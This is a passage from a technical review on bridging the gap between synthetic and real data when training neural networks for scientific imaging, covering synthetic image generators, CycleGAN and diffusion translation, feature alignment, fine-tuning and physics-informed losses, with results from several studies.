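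To make irregular outlines, the VibrantLeaves generator scatters points in a disc, joins them into a jagged shape, then blurs the shape and thresholds it at half brightness to round the corners. It simulates depth of field by stacking three layers with different amounts of blur. The generator still depends partly on real data, because it takes its colours from randomly chosen photographs. Colours drawn evenly from all possible values looked unnatural and worked much less well. The 2026 ptychography study solved a similar problem by drawing amplitude and phase values jointly from a real reconstruction.

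### Which properties matter

Achddou and colleagues trained the same denoising network on several kinds of image and tested it on photographs with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the average score over five photograph collections, along with two statistics of the training images. The gradient difference compares how often brightness steps of each size occur in the training images and in photographs, and is 0 for a perfect match. The spectral exponent describes how fast power falls as spatial frequency increases.

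| Training images | Gradient difference | Spectral exponent | Score (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0 | 1.43 | 33.91 |
| VibrantLeaves | 0.006 | 1.41 | 33.19 |
| Video game scenes | 0.015 | 1.49 | 33.09 |
| Dead leaves with texture | 0.228 | 0.99 | 31.85 |
| Plain dead leaves | 0.286 | 1.73 | 31.60 |
| Simple 3D shapes | 0.517 | 1.67 | 31.48 |
| Black-and-white fractals | 1.917 | 0.51 | 17.13 |

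Before denoising, the noisy photographs scored 20.59, so the network trained on fractals made them worse. Fractals contain detail at many scales, but these had only two brightness values, which made them a more extreme case of low-entropy data than the digits in the ImageNet and MNIST experiment.

The datasets rank in exactly the same order by score as by gradient difference, while the spectral exponents track the scores less closely. This suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because the datasets differ in many other ways and the two dead-leaves sets swapped places with a simpler network. VibrantLeaves matched the score of the video game scenes without imitating real objects, so realistic local structure seems to matter more for denoising than recognisable content.

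Removing a property from the VibrantLeaves training images caused related errors in the network's output. Without simulated depth of field, the network added false sharp edges to blurred backgrounds. Without random texture, it turned grass into distorted waves, although its scores barely changed. The network trained on plain dead leaves images tended to build complicated structures out of small circles.

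Varied training data can also make a network more robust. The VibrantLeaves network lost less accuracy than the one trained on photographs when the test pictures were rotated or shrunk. It also trailed that network by less on medical and satellite images than on ordinary photographs.

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* examined a different task, image recognition. The team first trained a network on 1.3 million unlabelled images to give similar internal descriptions to two altered views of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's descriptions of labelled photographs from 1,000 categories.

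| Images in the first stage | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Noise with photograph-like spectrum, colours and texture statistics | 35.3% |
| Patterns from an untrained image-generating network | 38.1% |
| Four generators combined | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

The combined set had 1.3 million images from each of four generators, so it was larger as well as more varied. Size alone probably does not explain its lead, because the network trained on the best single generator improved only from 38.1% to 38.9% when the team gave it new images throughout training.

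Across a wider set of generators, the team compared accuracy with two measures of similarity to real photographs. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated set covers. Accuracy rose with recall (a correlation of 0.83) and fell with precision (−0.67). The negative correlation arose because the most realistic generators, such as simulated 3D scenes, covered only a narrow range. Among generators with the same recall, higher precision helped slightly. These results suggest choosing variety over realism when a generator cannot provide both.

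This advice applies less directly to reconstruction, because a reconstruction network has to return the right values, while a classifier needs only the right category. The one-value example shows that too much variety lets more noise into the reconstructed values.

Dead leaves did worst of the artificial image sets in this large test, which gives little reason to prefer them. They have done better in image restoration, where *Hybrid Training of Denoising Networks to Improve the Texture Acutance* (2024) reports that networks trained on dead leaves performed nearly as well as those trained on real images in several tasks. In ptychography, polygons and blurred noise were competitive with dead leaves.

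### Artificial objects tested on real measurements

GedankenNet shows that simulated training objects need not resemble the real specimen. Its training set contained about 100,000 simulated examples. For each one, a program used one random image as the amplitude and an unrelated one as the phase, then calculated the holograms at two distances. The loss compared these holograms with those that the network's output would produce.

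The team tested the network on lung, prostate and salivary gland tissue and on Pap smears, using reference reconstructions from eight holograms. Two other networks, trained on the same artificial data to match the objects directly, did worse on all four specimen types.

Vong and colleagues found the same thing in X-ray ptychography in 2025. They trained a version of their network to match the synthetic objects pixel by pixel. It did markedly worse on real measurements than PtychoPINN-torch, even for the test pattern whose probe it had trained on.

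A likely reason is that training a network to match objects rewards it for learning what the generator usually makes, while training it to match measurements rewards it for finding any object that explains the data. Matching measurements only works if they contain enough information to rule out wrong objects. GedankenNet used two holograms of each specimen, and PtychoPINN-torch used overlapping diffraction patterns.

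Linking amplitude and phase in the training data helps only if they are also linked in real specimens. Doing so made GedankenNet worse but improved contrast in the 2026 ptychography study, and the specimens may explain the difference. In stained tissue, the dye absorbs light without necessarily delaying it in proportion, so amplitude and phase may be less closely linked than in X-ray specimens.

In the 2025 ptychography study, 28,000 simulated patterns were enough if the training data included a similar probe and sufficient fine detail. Vong and colleagues contrast this with an electron ptychography study that needed 250,000 photographs to recover phase alone. On the largest dataset, their network was about 555 times faster than 500 iterations of a conventional algorithm, but its images were less accurate. Vong and colleagues therefore recommend using the network to guide experiments in progress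 and training it on a library of probes the instrument is likely to produce.

A laboratory can also train a network on artificial objects without having it learn the instrument. In *Ptychographic phase retrieval via a deep-learning-assisted iterative algorithm*, Yamada, Akaishi and colleagues (2024) trained a network only to remove noise from images, using 1,000 dead-leaves images that took six minutes to generate. In each round of reconstruction, a conventional algorithm updates the object and the probe from the measured patterns, and the network then denoises the object. If the instrument changes, the laboratory adjusts the algorithm's equations and does not need to retrain the network.

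In simulated low-light measurements, this method gave better resolution after 150 rounds than two conventional algorithms after 300. The team also tested it on real X-ray data from a star-shaped test pattern and ink toner particles, recorded at the SPring-8 facility in Japan. They discarded some diffraction patterns to reduce the overlap between neighbouring positions from 75% to 37.5%. The conventional algorithms' images deteriorated badly, while the new method's images stayed close to its own results at 75% overlap. This comparison shows stability more than accuracy, because any error that occurs at both overlaps would go unnoticed.

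The method is also much slower than a single pass through a network. Each round took 3.6 seconds on the team's computer, so 150 rounds took about nine minutes.

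## Matching generated data to unlabelled real data

Domain randomisation covers only the faults that someone thought to vary. Most laboratories also have many real measurements of unknown objects, and these contain the instrument's actual faults. Image translation uses these real measurements to alter the generated ones until they look real. Feature alignment instead trains the network so that its internal representations of generated and real data have the same distribution. In their basic form, neither method requires knowing which object produced a real measurement.

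### Image translation with CycleGAN

CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), learns to translate between two collections of images that have no matching pairs. For synthetic measurements s and real measurements r, it trains four networks together:

- Generator G turns a synthetic measurement into a realistic one.
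- Generator F turns a real measurement into a synthetic-looking one.
- Discriminator D_R estimates the probability that an image is a real measurement and not an output of G.
- Discriminator D_S does the same for synthetic measurements and the outputs of F.

The adversarial loss for G and D_R is

L_adv(G, D_R) = E[log D_R(r)] + E[log(1 − D_R(G(s)))]

The discriminator is trained to raise this value by telling translated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to lower it by making them harder to tell apart. If real and translated images become indistinguishable, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image.

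This loss concerns only the collection as a whole. A generator could turn the simulation of one specimen into a realistic picture of a different one, and the collection would still look right. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a cycle loss, which requires each image to survive a round trip:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(s)) − s‖₁ + E‖G(F(r)) − r‖₁

total = L_adv(G, D_R) + L_adv(F, D_S) + 10 · L_cyc

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute pixel differences. After training, the laboratory needs only G. It uses G to translate each synthetic measurement and keeps the original object as the target.

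The cycle loss requires F to undo G's changes, but it doesn't require G to preserve the image's content. If G mirrors every image from left to right and F mirrors it back, the cycle loss is zero. If mirrored scenes are equally common in the real data, the discriminators can't detect the change either, yet every target would be mirrored relative to its translated image. In ptychography, neighbouring diffraction patterns describe overlapping patches of the specimen, so a translator that alters each pattern separately can also make them inconsistent with each other.

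### Translated simulations of metal grains

*Physics Informed Generative AI Enabling Labour Free Segmentation For Microscopy Analysis* applies CycleGAN to scanning electron microscope images of crystal grains. The team simulated grain growth in 300 structures with about 112 grains each, similar to the real material. Simple thresholding gave an exact map of the grain boundaries in each simulation. CycleGAN then added realistic texture to the simulated images, and the team trained a segmentation network on 180 translated images and altered copies.

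The overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.88 on real images. The boundary score, which accounts for both missed and false boundaries, was 0.90, but the paper's conclusion gives 0.91 for both measures.

The same network did worse when trained on untextured simulations, so translating the simulations helped. It also did worse when trained on real images, but that training set had only a handful of labelled patches, expanded to 90 images by rotation, scaling and similar changes. The result therefore shows only that translated simulations can beat a very small set of labelled real images. The test set had just four patches. In a map of image features, the translated images clustered in the middle of the range covered by real ones, so they probably under-represented unusual appearances.

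### Translation with diffusion models

Boehm and Dey (2026) report in *High-Fidelity Synthetic Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Generation Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that GANs often lose fine structural detail and are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Diffusion models can also translate a synthetic image into a realistic one, by adding noise to the image and then removing it.

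Dehghanmanshadi and Tavanapong (2025), in *Reducing Domain Gap with Diffusion-Based Domain Adaptation for Cell Counting*, did this for fluorescence microscopy:

1. A program draws clusters of bright ellipses on a noisy background and records the centre of each "cell".
2. A small network learns a style token from a real image. The token is a list of numbers that takes the place of a text prompt in Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.
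3. An encoder compresses the synthetic image and the real one. The program then shifts and rescales the compressed synthetic image to give it the mean and standard deviation of the real one.
4. The program adds noise to the result z, giving z_t = √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is random noise and a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases.
5. Stable Diffusion removes the noise under the guidance of the style token, and a decoder produces the finished image.

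The starting point t sets the amount of noise. More noise allows a stronger change of style but erases more of the layout. The team started 70% of the way to pure noise.

They then trained a counting network in three ways and tested it on 24 real images. The full real dataset averages 141 cells per image. The table gives the mean absolute error in cells, which was 27.74 after training on 95 real images alone.

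| Training method | With original synthetic images | With translated images |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images first, then real ones | 41.20 | 26.25 |
| Equal numbers of both in every batch | 33.10 | 27.70 |
| Images spliced together from both | 29.85 | 25.95 |

Translation reduced the error by 4 to 15 cells compared with the original synthetic images. The improvement over real data alone was at most 1.8 cells, and the team had used the 24 test images to choose a setting of the splicing method. Translation thus mostly removed the harm the original synthetic images had done. Every run used real labels, so the experiment does not show how well translated images would work by themselves.

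In a series where the program added one cell at a time, the diffusion model also sometimes drew an extra cell, merged two neighbours or left one out, so the recorded count no longer matched the image. The team kept only 618 of 1,000 translated images and often discarded crowded ones, where the layout had changed most. This filtering removes wrong labels but leaves fewer examples of the scenes that are hardest to count.

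### Feature alignment

Feature alignment divides the network into an encoder f, which turns a measurement into a list of features, and an output stage h, which turns the features into an answer. The adversarial version adds a domain classifier D that tries to tell from the features whether a measurement is synthetic or real. The encoder and output stage minimise

task loss on synthetic data − α · (loss of D)

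while D minimises its own loss. The weight α sets how strongly the encoder tries to confuse D. This resembles the classifier test for detecting the gap, except that the encoder now trains to make the test fail.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains all the components at once by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier, D. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the encoder is updated in the direction that hinders D.

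Moment matching replaces the domain classifier with a direct comparison of statistics. CORAL compares covariances, which describe how much features vary and how they vary together. If a synthetic feature takes the values −1 and 1 equally often and a real one takes −3 and 3, their means are equal but their variances are 1 and 9, so CORAL detects the difference. It would miss the difference between a feature that is always −1 or 1 and a normally distributed one with the same mean and variance. The maximum mean discrepancy can detect such differences if its kernel is suitable.

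### Alignment in cryo-electron tomography

Cryo-electron tomography images frozen cells in three dimensions, and researchers then have to identify the molecules in small, very noisy volumes. Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Synthetic-to-Real Gap with Hierarchical Adaptation*, combined a simple form of translation with moment matching. A trainable module adjusts the position, shape, blur, contrast and brightness of each synthetic volume, and an alignment term brings the features of synthetic and real volumes together. The loss is

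½ · synthetic label error + real label error + 0.2 · alignment error

They trained on 750 synthetic volumes and either three or five labelled real volumes per class, and tested on two public datasets, Noble and Qiang. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs. The moment-matching row shows the better result from CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy.

| Training | Noble, 3 per class | Noble, 5 per class | Qiang, 3 per class | Qiang, 5 per class |
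|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 55.8 | 62.0 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
| Real and synthetic, no alignment | 62.3 | 62.1 | 51.9 | 57.3 |
| Adversarial alignment | 51.5 | 66.9 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Moment matching | 61.5 | 65.1 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Moment matching and input adjustment | 62.4 | 67.5 | 54.8 | 59.2 |

The full method beat training on real data alone by 5 to 14 percentage points, but in three of the four tests most of this gain came from mixing in synthetic data. The full method beat plain mixing by only 0.1, 5.3, 2.8 and 2.0 points, and the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about 3 to 10 points. Adversarial alignment did worse than plain mixing in three tests.

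Even these small gains are uncertain. On the Noble data, the reported versions are not the ones with the best validation accuracy. Choosing those would have given 54.9% and 62.1%, no better than plain mixing. The 59.2% on Qiang, the only result significantly better than alignment alone, came from a blending weight of 1, which switches off the input adjustment in the published formula.

### When the proportions differ

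Both families assume that generated and real data should have the same distribution. The assumption is wrong if the two collections contain different things in different proportions.

Suppose half of the synthetic images contain a defect, because the laboratory wanted plenty of examples, but only 5% of the real ones do. Let e be the share of all synthetic images in which translation erases a defect, and a the share in which it adds one. For the translated collection to match the real one exactly,

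0.50 − e + a = 0.05, so e = 0.45 + a

Translation must therefore change the defect status of at least 45% of the images by erasing at least nine in ten defects. The targets still describe the simulated objects, so they are wrong for these images.

A reconstruction network trained on the translated measurements would learn this mistake. Out of 100 translated measurements, 95 look clean, but 45 of those have a defective object as their target. If the defect is always in the same place and the loss is squared error, the best output for a clean measurement shows the defect at 45/95, or 47%, of its full contrast. The network would then add this faint defect to its reconstructions of real specimens that have none.

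Such changes happen in practice. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari trained networks on simulated brain scans to translate one type of scan, FLAIR, into another, T1. In every CycleGAN run, half of the FLAIR training images contained a tumour, while the share among the T1 images ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in translations of 300 unseen images.

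As the share of T1 training images with tumours rose, the classifier detected tumours in more of CycleGAN's translations. A model trained on healthy T1 images removed tumours from images of sick patients, and one trained only on T1 images with tumours added them to images of healthy patients. The classifier was 80% accurate, so the percentages are approximate, but the changes are also visible in the images.

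The cycle loss did not prevent this. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes evidence that CycleGAN can hide features of the original image in its translation. A tumour can become invisible in the translated image but leave enough of a trace for the reverse generator to restore it.

Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on matched pairs of scans. A network trained only to minimise absolute pixel error showed the least bias, though it could not translate tumours properly if it had never trained on any. Matched pairs of synthetic and experimental data are seldom available, because creating one would require knowing the exact object that was measured.

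They advise doctors not to interpret translated images, but they do not discourage using them as extra training data. That use is safer only if the targets are still correct for the translated images. In X-ray scans of concrete, the same pressure to match real images can enlarge pores if large pores are more common in the real images, according to *SF-Flow*. A segmentation network trained on these images with the original labels would then learn to mark the enlarged part of each pore as solid material.

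### Limits of aligned features

Feature alignment leaves the images unchanged, but different proportions of defects in the two domains still cause errors. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the output stage must report defects at the same rate, q, in both. The error rate is then at least |0.50 − q| on synthetic data and at least |q − 0.05| on real data, so the two add up to at least 0.45. A network that makes no mistakes on synthetic data therefore gets at least 45% of real images wrong.

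Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general bound of this kind:

ε_syn + ε_real ≥ ½ · (d_labels − d_features)²

Here ε_syn and ε_real are the error rates, and the two distances measure how far apart the synthetic and real distributions are, one for labels and one for features. The bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. With perfect alignment and defect rates of 50% and 5%, it gives a minimum of about 0.10. This is weaker than the 0.45 from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

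Equal proportions do not guarantee success either. In their counterexample, synthetic inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. Real inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to anything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. An encoder that adds 1 to the synthetic inputs and subtracts 1 from the real ones aligns the two sets perfectly, since both then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. But class 1 is now the upper half of that range for synthetic data and the lower half for real data. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. In the Ben-David bound, alignment reduces the distance d to zero but raises the joint error λ from 0 to 1.

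Zhao and colleagues also used adversarial alignment to train networks on three collections of digit images in which some digits are more common than others. Accuracy on the unlabelled target collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, even though accuracy on the labelled training data kept improving. A laboratory without labels for its real data would not see this decline, so it would not know when to stop training.

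### Constraining the content

One response is to restrict what translation may change. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests an additional loss on regions where a mask marks an important feature. This suits simulated data well, because the location of every feature is known from the simulation.

*Abdominal Ultrasound Simulation from Semantic Labels using Paired Label-to-Physics-Based Image Translation* (2026) uses a related constraint. It adds to CycleGAN a segmentation network trained to find 16 abdominal structures, and an extra loss penalises translated images in which the organs move. The constraint depends on the accuracy of the segmentation network, and it does not directly protect structures outside the 16, such as an unexpected tumour.

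*SF-Flow* trains an image generator on real scans alone and introduces the simulated layout only during generation, so it doesn't need to learn a translation. It turns the layout into a template by giving each material its average brightness. At selected steps, a solver looks for the smallest change to the developing image that makes its low spatial frequencies match the template and keeps the maximum mean discrepancy between generated and real images below a limit.

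On scans of concrete, powders and printed metal, this method followed the layouts much more closely than earlier methods, including one based on unpaired translation. But the frequency condition only controls features wider than about seven pixels. Smaller pores may not appear where the layout shows them, so a simulated map of them is still an unreliable label.

### Correcting the proportions

A more direct response is to make the proportions equal before matching. In the defect example, giving each defective synthetic image a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each clean one a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 reproduces the real proportions. A laboratory that controls its generator can instead generate 5% defects while training the translator, then apply the trained translator to a set with any proportion of defects. However, the translator may render defects poorly because its training data contains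 few of them.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Efficient Sim-to-Real Data Augmentation in Micro-Object Pose Estimation* (2025) similarly balances rendered and real microscope images. It sorts them into segments using an image filter, then discards images at random until each segment has equal numbers of both.

Correcting the proportions requires knowing them, but the real images have no labels. A classifier can provide an estimate. Suppose it flags 90% of defective synthetic images and 10% of clean ones, and flags 14% of the real images. If p is the real defect rate, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14, which gives p = 0.05. This assumes that the classifier's hit and false alarm rates are the same on real images, but they may well differ because of the synthetic-to-experimental gap. If the false alarm rate on real images were 14%, a set with no defects could produce the same result.

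Adversarial Distribution Alignment (ADA) corrects the proportions of objects without classifying them. Nelson, Kreiman and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Simulation-to-Experiment Gap with Generative Models using Adversarial Distribution Alignment*, start with a generative model of complete objects, trained on simulations. They then look for the smallest change to this model that makes its simulated measurements match the distribution of real ones. With one kind of measurement, the solution is

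p_new(x) = p_sim(x) · q_real(y) / q_sim(y)

Here y is the measurement that object x would give, and q_real and q_sim are how often y occurs in the real and simulated data. If defects are always visible in y, this formula gives the same weights of 0.1 and 1.9. In terms of Bayes' rule, ADA corrects the prior without changing the forward model. Each object keeps its own measurement, so no target becomes wrong.

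With several kinds of measurement, there is no such simple formula, and ADA trains the model step by step:

1. The generative model produces a batch of objects.
2. The forward model computes the measurements that they would give.
3. For each kind of measurement, a critic network estimates the distance between the generated and real distributions.
4. Training changes the generative model to reduce these distances, with a penalty for moving away from the original simulation.

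Nelson and colleagues tested ADA on two small proteins, Trp-cage and BBL. The original model had learned from 100,000 simulated structures of each, and for Trp-cage it produced unfolded shapes too often. The target was 29 experimentally determined structures for Trp-cage and 21 for BBL, which ADA could access only through noisy electron microscope images. The table shows how much the distribution of protein sizes, which ADA did not use in training, differed from the experimental one.

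| Model | Trp-cage | BBL |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Matching only the images' first and second moments | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| ADA, signal as strong as the noise | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| ADA, signal a tenth as strong | 0.36 | 0.33 |

This is a large improvement over simulation alone, while matching moments gave almost none. The largest deviation from the experimental structures fell less, from 1.18 to 0.91 nanometres for Trp-cage, so some unrealistic shapes remained.

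The team simulated the microscope images from real structures, with a known forward model that ADA also used. In another test, ADA had to infer the noise level, and the size distance for Trp-cage still fell to 0.25. A real microscope could differ from its forward model in many other ways, and ADA would then change the objects to try to account for the difference.

### Adding a few labels

A few labelled real examples can expose errors that unlabelled data cannot. In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, one labelled real point would show that the aligned classes are reversed. This is a reason to include real labels in the loss, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do, even before fine-tuning on them becomes practical. Labels also help estimate class proportions. If 5% of real images contain a defect, a random sample of 100 labelled images estimates that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage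 points. But only about five of those images would show a defect, too few to check whether the translator draws defects correctly.

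## Training and correcting with real measurements

A laboratory that has labels for more than a few real measurements can fine-tune its network, which means continuing the training on a smaller, usually real, dataset. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network on synthetic data.
2. Choose which layers to update and freeze the rest, so that their weights stay as they are. A common choice is to freeze the encoder, which extracts features from the measurement, and to update the decoder, which turns the features into an answer.
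3. Lower the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.
4. Continue training on the real pairs until the error on held-out real measurements stops falling.
5. Test the network on synthetic data again to see whether it has lost anything.

### How many labels fine-tuning needs

Vallabhapurapu, Candido and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning in *Machine Learning for Charge State Characterization of Isolated Double Quantum Dots*. A quantum dot is a tiny trap for electrons, and engineers must know how many electrons a pair of dots holds before using it in a quantum computer. They find this number by counting near-vertical lines in a charge map, an image of sensor current against gate voltages.

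The team first trained a network on more than 100,000 synthetic maps. The generator drew lines and added noise and background structure, without simulating the device. The team then fine-tuned the network on 6,452 hand-labelled maps from 16 devices, with the encoder frozen and 28% of the weights trainable. The learning rate was 0.001 for the output head and 0.0001 for the other trainable weights. The table shows how often the network counted the lines exactly in 1,131 maps from 16 other devices.

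| Training | All labels | 5% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic maps only | 61.4% | – |
| Synthetic maps, then fine-tuning | 95.3% | 90.9% |
| Real maps only | 96.4% | 32.1% |

When only 5% of the labels were used, about 320 maps, the network was useful with pretraining and useless without it. Pretraining brought no benefit when all the labels were used. The network trained only on real maps then did slightly better, possibly because it could adjust every layer, while the pretrained network's encoder was frozen.

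Without fine-tuning, the network trained on synthetic maps scored 61%, no better than a carefully tuned conventional line counter. Fine-tuning on 20% of the labels gave almost the same accuracy as fine-tuning on all of them. Vallabhapurapu and colleagues therefore expect labelling maps of new kinds of device to help more than labelling more maps of the same kinds.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can destroy abilities that the network gained from synthetic data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The error on the fine-tuning specimens keeps falling while this happens, so only tests on other objects reveal the damage. In the one-value example with noise of 0.1, suppose the generator had a spread of 0.2 and the real specimens used for fine-tuning have a spread of only 0.05.

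| Network | Gain | Squared error on the fine-tuning specimens | Squared error on a feature of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.0065 | 0.0128 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.1028 |

The first error falls by more than two-thirds, while the second rises eightfold. Freezing more layers limits both the damage and how far the network can adapt, but freezing fewer requires more labels to avoid overfitting.

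The length of fine-tuning also matters. In the linear denoiser that Wang and Pehlevan analysed, coarse patterns adapt much faster than fine detail. If reconstruction networks behave similarly, short fine-tuning corrects background and contrast first and leaves the network's handling of fine detail much as it was after synthetic training. This would help when the real specimens have little fine detail, as with the test pattern TP2.

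### Real and simulated flows

*RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used five physical systems to compare training on simulated data, training on real data, and fine-tuning. The networks had to use the recent past of a flow or flame to predict how it would develop. This is a different task from reconstructing an object, but the networks again have to work on real measurements that differ from the simulated ones.

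The benchmark has 736 trajectories, each more than 2,000 frames long, and pairs real experiments with simulations under the same conditions. Four of its five systems are water flows past a fixed cylinder, a cylinder with controlled motion, a cylinder that the flow sets vibrating, and a foil. To measure these flows, the team added tiny glass beads to a water tunnel, lit them with a thin sheet of laser light and calculated the water's velocity from high-speed video. The fifth system is a swirling flame of ammonia, methane and air, and a camera recorded the light it emitted.

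All the tests used real trajectories under conditions that the real training set did not include. Before training on the simulations, the team added noise to them and randomly hid variables that the real instruments do not record. The table gives the relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the true values, averaged over ten networks for the four water flows.

| System | Simulated training | Real training | Simulated training, then fine-tuning |
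|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder | 0.2356 | 0.1106 | 0.0997 |
| Controlled cylinder | 0.1947 | 0.0910 | 0.0875 |
| Vibrating cylinder | 0.2435 | 0.1036 | 0.0999 |
| Foil | 0.0505 | 0.0261 | 0.0213 |

Across all five systems, training on real measurements gave a relative error 9.39% to 78.91% lower than training on simulated data, depending on the network and the system. Fine-tuning lowered the average errors further, but by much less. The average for the foil is slightly uncertain because two of the networks have identical published results in every fine-tuning column, which may be a copying error. The flame was far harder to predict. A U-Net's relative error on the flame was 0.729 after training on simulated data, 0.549 after training on real measurements and 0.540 after fine-tuning.

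The paper's abstract says that pretraining on simulations "consistently improves both accuracy and convergence". The averages support this, but many individual results do not. On the Cylinder data, four of the ten networks had a higher relative error after pretraining and fine-tuning than after real training alone:

| Network | Real training | Simulated training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.0701 | 0.0728 |
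| CNO | about 0.090 | 0.1013 |
| MWT | 0.0832 | 0.0850 |
| GK-Transformer | 0.0898 | 0.0908 |

The U-Net trained only on real data had the lowest relative error of any network on this system. Most of the average improvement came from one other network, WDNO, whose error fell from 0.1666 to 0.0969. Without WDNO, the average reduction in error is 4% instead of about 10%.

The results also depend on the error measure. The U-Net, CNO and GK-Transformer improved on the Cylinder data in root-mean-square error, while MWT and the large version of DPOT did not. DPOT had already been trained on simulations of many other equations, and neither version of it improved in relative error with further training on simulations of the controlled cylinder or the foil.

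Pretraining also saved training steps. Hu and colleagues counted the updates that fine-tuning needed to match the best result of training on real data alone, then divided that count by the number of updates the real-data training needed. For the water flows, the ratio averaged between about 0.50 and 0.65. On the Cylinder data, it ranged from 0.11 for a network called FNO to 1 (no saving) for three others. The ratio excludes the updates spent on pretraining, so it measures a saving only for a laboratory that already has a pretrained network.

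Part of the benefit of pretraining may also come from wider coverage of conditions. Every real trajectory has a simulated partner, and pretraining used all the simulations, including the partners of the test trajectories. Networks trained only on real data had no examples from the test conditions. The comparison is still realistic, because a laboratory can simulate conditions it has not yet measured.

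Networks trained on real data still lose fine detail when they are trained to minimize squared error. In *ReAl*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark and added a second network that learns the first network's errors. The second network generates a random but plausible correction, which is added to the first network's prediction. The method, with a further stage of training that rewarded accurate long-term forecasts, cut the average root-mean-square error by 34.3% at the first prediction step and 45.4% at the twentieth.

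The loss of detail alone cannot explain an improvement this large. If the first networks had returned the exact posterior mean, adding a random correction would have doubled the squared error on average. They must therefore have made other errors that the second network could correct.

### Mixing real and simulated data

Instead of using the two kinds of data in turn, a laboratory can train on both at once. With squared error, the ideal output for a measurement y is then a weighted average:

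output = [w · p_real(y) · m_real + (1 − w) · p_syn(y) · m_syn] / [w · p_real(y) + (1 − w) · p_syn(y)]

Here w is the share of real examples, p_real(y) and p_syn(y) are how often the measurement y occurs in each kind of data, and m_real and m_syn are the averages of the objects that produce y in each. Suppose the real detector adds a background of 0.1 that the simulation omits, so that the same measurement comes from an object of 0.5 in real data and 0.6 in synthetic data. If the measurement is equally common in both, training on a mixture with 6.25% real examples gives an estimate of 0.594, and an equal mixture gives 0.55. Fine-tuning on real data alone would bring the estimate to 0.5.

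Training on a mix of real and synthetic measurements protects against forgetting but leaves some of the simulator's bias in place. The bias disappears if the network can distinguish the two kinds of measurement, for example by dead pixels, because it can then learn a separate answer for each. But it then learns less about real measurements from the synthetic ones.

The order of simulated and real data in training can also matter. Chalapathi, Sternlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems*, trained networks on more than 50 million real electron microscope images of single protein particles and on simulated images of 268,000 molecular structures. Training with many real images from the start was unstable and could collapse, leaving the network unable to produce useful descriptions of the images. They therefore began with 93.75% simulated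 and 6.25% real images for 50,000 steps, gradually raised the real share to half over the next 50,000, and then kept it there.

A likely reason is that the simulated images gave a cleaner training signal. The networks learned to give matching descriptions to two images of the same molecule. A simulation can guarantee that both images show the same structure, whereas two particles from one experiment may differ in shape or composition. A network that reconstructs objects from labelled pairs cannot collapse in quite the same way, so the schedule may matter less for it.

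Egebjerg and Wüstner (2026), in *SimAQ*, trained a network to identify structures inside yeast cells in X-ray tomograms (three-dimensional images computed from views at many angles). They combined simulated cells with a few annotated real tomograms so that the network could adapt to real noise while retaining the cell structure it had learned from the simulations. The simulation included cracks in the ice, missing angles and uneven illumination. Because absorption varied between experiments, they also rescaled the values in each tomogram to a standard distribution. This rescaling is harmless for outlining structures, but it would remove information needed by a network that must return absorption values.

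### Learning without labels

If a laboratory has a forward model, it can train on real measurements without knowing the objects behind them. In ptychography, this works as follows:

1. The network receives a recorded diffraction pattern and outputs an object.
2. The forward model computes the pattern that this object would give.
3. A loss function compares the predicted pattern with the recorded one.
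4. The optimiser calculates how each weight affects the loss, through the forward model as well as the network, and adjusts the weights.

The loss in PtychoPINN-torch and related networks follows from the Poisson distribution. For a pixel with a recorded count n and a predicted mean μ, it is

loss = μ − n · log μ

The loss is lowest when the predicted photon count μ equals the measured count n. If the prediction is 21% too high, the loss rises by 1.94 for a pixel with 100 photons but by only 0.08 for one with 4. The same percentage error raises the loss more in a bright pixel, where photon noise is smaller relative to the signal.

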